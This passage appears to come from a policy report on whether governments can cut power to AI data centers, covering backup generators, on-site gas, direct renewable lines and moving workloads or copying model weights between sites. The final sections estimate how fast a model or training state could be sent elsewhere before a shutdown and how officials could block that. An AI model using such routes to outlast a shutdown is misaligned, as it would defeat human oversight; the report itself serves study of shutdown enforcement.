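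A British trial relied on software, as the Phoenix trial did. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that a data center received more than 200 simulated requests from the grid over five days in December 2025. The data center cut its demand by up to 40 percent, sometimes for as long as 10 hours, while critical workloads ran as normal. Less urgent work presumably slowed down or waited.

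All these methods make it hard to check from the grid side whether a shutdown has worked. Hebei Daily (2026) reports that Jibei has a platform that tracks the electricity use of 117 computing centers. The platform would show within minutes that a site had stopped drawing grid power, but not whether the operator had turned off the servers or started diesel generators. To tell the difference, officials would need a meter on the generators, a thermal image of the cooling equipment or an inspector in the building.

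Chinese rules also push operators to keep data centers running when the government wants them shut down. The 2023 Measures from the National Development and Reform Commission (国家发展改革委) already require standby generators to run when dispatchers need them in a shortage, and Shanghai is planning rules for calling on data centers' diesel generators. Staff who have practiced this would probably start the generators when the grid company told them to disconnect, unless the order explicitly forbade it.

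### On-site gas plants

A gas plant beside a data center doesn't rely on a tank of fuel that will run out, so if it can run without the grid, it may be able to supply the computers for months. The Shanghai site that Caterpillar describes was short of power for its third and fourth phases and turned to ENN, a company that builds and runs small gas-fired plants for its customers. In Frankfurt, the data center company CyrusOne and the energy company E.ON announced plans in 2025 for on-site gas generation to support another 61 MW of computing.

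On-site gas generation needs a steady flow of gas. At 40 percent efficiency, 100 MW of gas engines burn about 25,000 cubic meters an hour, far more than a site could normally store. Closing the valve on the site's pipe would stop the engines within minutes, unless they can also burn diesel. Gas can therefore be easier to cut off than a full tank of diesel, if the government also has the legal power to give orders to the gas company. Large new sites in Ireland are simpler to cut off because the required generation normally reaches them through the grid's substation. At Stargate UAE, the state controls both the grid and the gas.

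### China's direct lines to wind and solar farms

China is also connecting data centers to wind and solar farms by private lines, which carry power straight to the customer instead of through the public grid (Shanghai government, *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection*, 2026). Chinese authorities had approved 99 such projects by April 2026, with 34 GW of wind and solar capacity. Most serve factories. By the end of September, only 12 of the approved projects were for computing sites, according to China Youth Daily (2026).

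These few projects are large. In Horinger, a 360 MW wind and solar farm supplies 43 percent of a data center project's electricity over dedicated lines, and the share should exceed 86 percent once two more phases open, 新华网 reports. In Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, a 500 MW solar plant began supplying data centers directly in May 2026, according to Huanqiu (2026). *张家口4个算力中心项目获批绿电直连项目* (郭, 2026) reports that four computing sites in Zhangjiakou also have approval for direct renewable supply. One, a Chindata site a few kilometers from its wind turbines and solar panels, is expected to save about 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

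A project in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, comes closest to independence from the grid. It combines 300 MW of wind and solar with 45 MW of batteries. The data center uses wind and solar power first, then batteries charged with the surplus, and takes grid power only as a last resort. The wind and solar should produce more than 800 gigawatt-hours a year for the site, an average of about 91 MW. But on a calm night they might produce almost nothing, and the batteries would probably last only a few hours.

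A direct line from a wind or solar farm may also fail when the grid is cut, because most wind turbines and solar panels use "grid-following" electronics, which measure the grid's alternating voltage and feed in current in step with it. Without the grid, they have no voltage to match and shut down. "Grid-forming" electronics create a steady voltage themselves. According to Hebei Daily, Jibei was still comparing grid-forming conversions of the two main types of wind turbine in October 2026, so many existing farms probably can't run a data center alone. A site's generators or batteries could set the voltage for the farm if engineers designed them to work together.

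In that case the wind farm would make the diesel last longer. If the 100 MW site from the earlier example got an average of 40 MW from the wind farm after the cut, its generators would supply the other 60 MW and burn 16,200 liters an hour. A 48-hour reserve would then last 80 hours. If the wind farm supplied an average of 90 MW, the reserve could last up to 20 days, though calm spells would use it up faster. To cut off the wind power as well, an order would have to cover the breaker on the private line in addition to those at the substation.

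### Moving the work to another site

A data center owner with a few hours of backup power can use that time to move computing to another site. China's grid companies are encouraging data centers to develop this ability, because moving computing from a crowded city to a windy province reduces the load on the city's grid.

In a December 2025 test, China Telecom moved several computing tasks from Shanghai to Fujian. A manager said the company could control the process within seconds and get a response within minutes (Wang, 2025, *State Grid and China Telecom successfully transfer computing power across provinces*). In May 2026, China Telecom sent tasks from the same part of Shanghai to Karamay in Xinjiang, more than 4,000 km away, and the Shanghai site's load fell by 75 percent, according to Caixin Global. The two sites had different types of hardware.

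Only tiny amounts of computing have been moved so far. During the Shanghai company's three-day trial of moving work to wherever electricity was cheapest, the models produced about 33 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over four million times as many, 新华网 reports. Sxcoal's *Qinghai power grid completes cross-province computing dispatch test* describes a transfer of about 984 kilowatt-hours from Wuxi to Qinghai, which a 100 MW site uses in 35 seconds. An industry executive told 中国证券报 (2026) that most Chinese computing clusters still run at whatever load their customers need and don't adjust to the grid.

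Transfers of computing work between data centers could become routine within a few years. Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* reports that the platform, which links buyers and sellers of computing, is due to cover all 31 provincial-level regions by 2028. China Daily reports that Range, a data center company, plans to provide 283 MW of adjustable load, partly by training large models when electricity demand is low. Software that can pause a training run until power is cheaper could also help an owner save the run and move it before a shutdown.

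Copying an AI system takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, occupies about 2 terabytes if each takes 2 bytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \times 8 \text{ bits per byte}}{10^{11} \text{ bits per second}} = 160 \text{ seconds}$$

The full state of a training run may be about seven times as large as the finished model and would take 19 minutes to send. A 15-minute battery would last long enough to send the finished model but not the full training state, while an owner with generators could easily send both. Restarting the run would be harder than sending it, because the owner would need thousands of free chips at another site, and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. Running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips.

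If the copy goes to another Chinese province, the central government can disconnect that site too, once officials know where it is, but it couldn't disconnect a site abroad. Officials could prevent either kind of transfer by ordering the network companies to cut the original site's data connections before the dispatcher opens the breaker, as long as the owner has had no warning and hasn't already stored a copy elsewhere.
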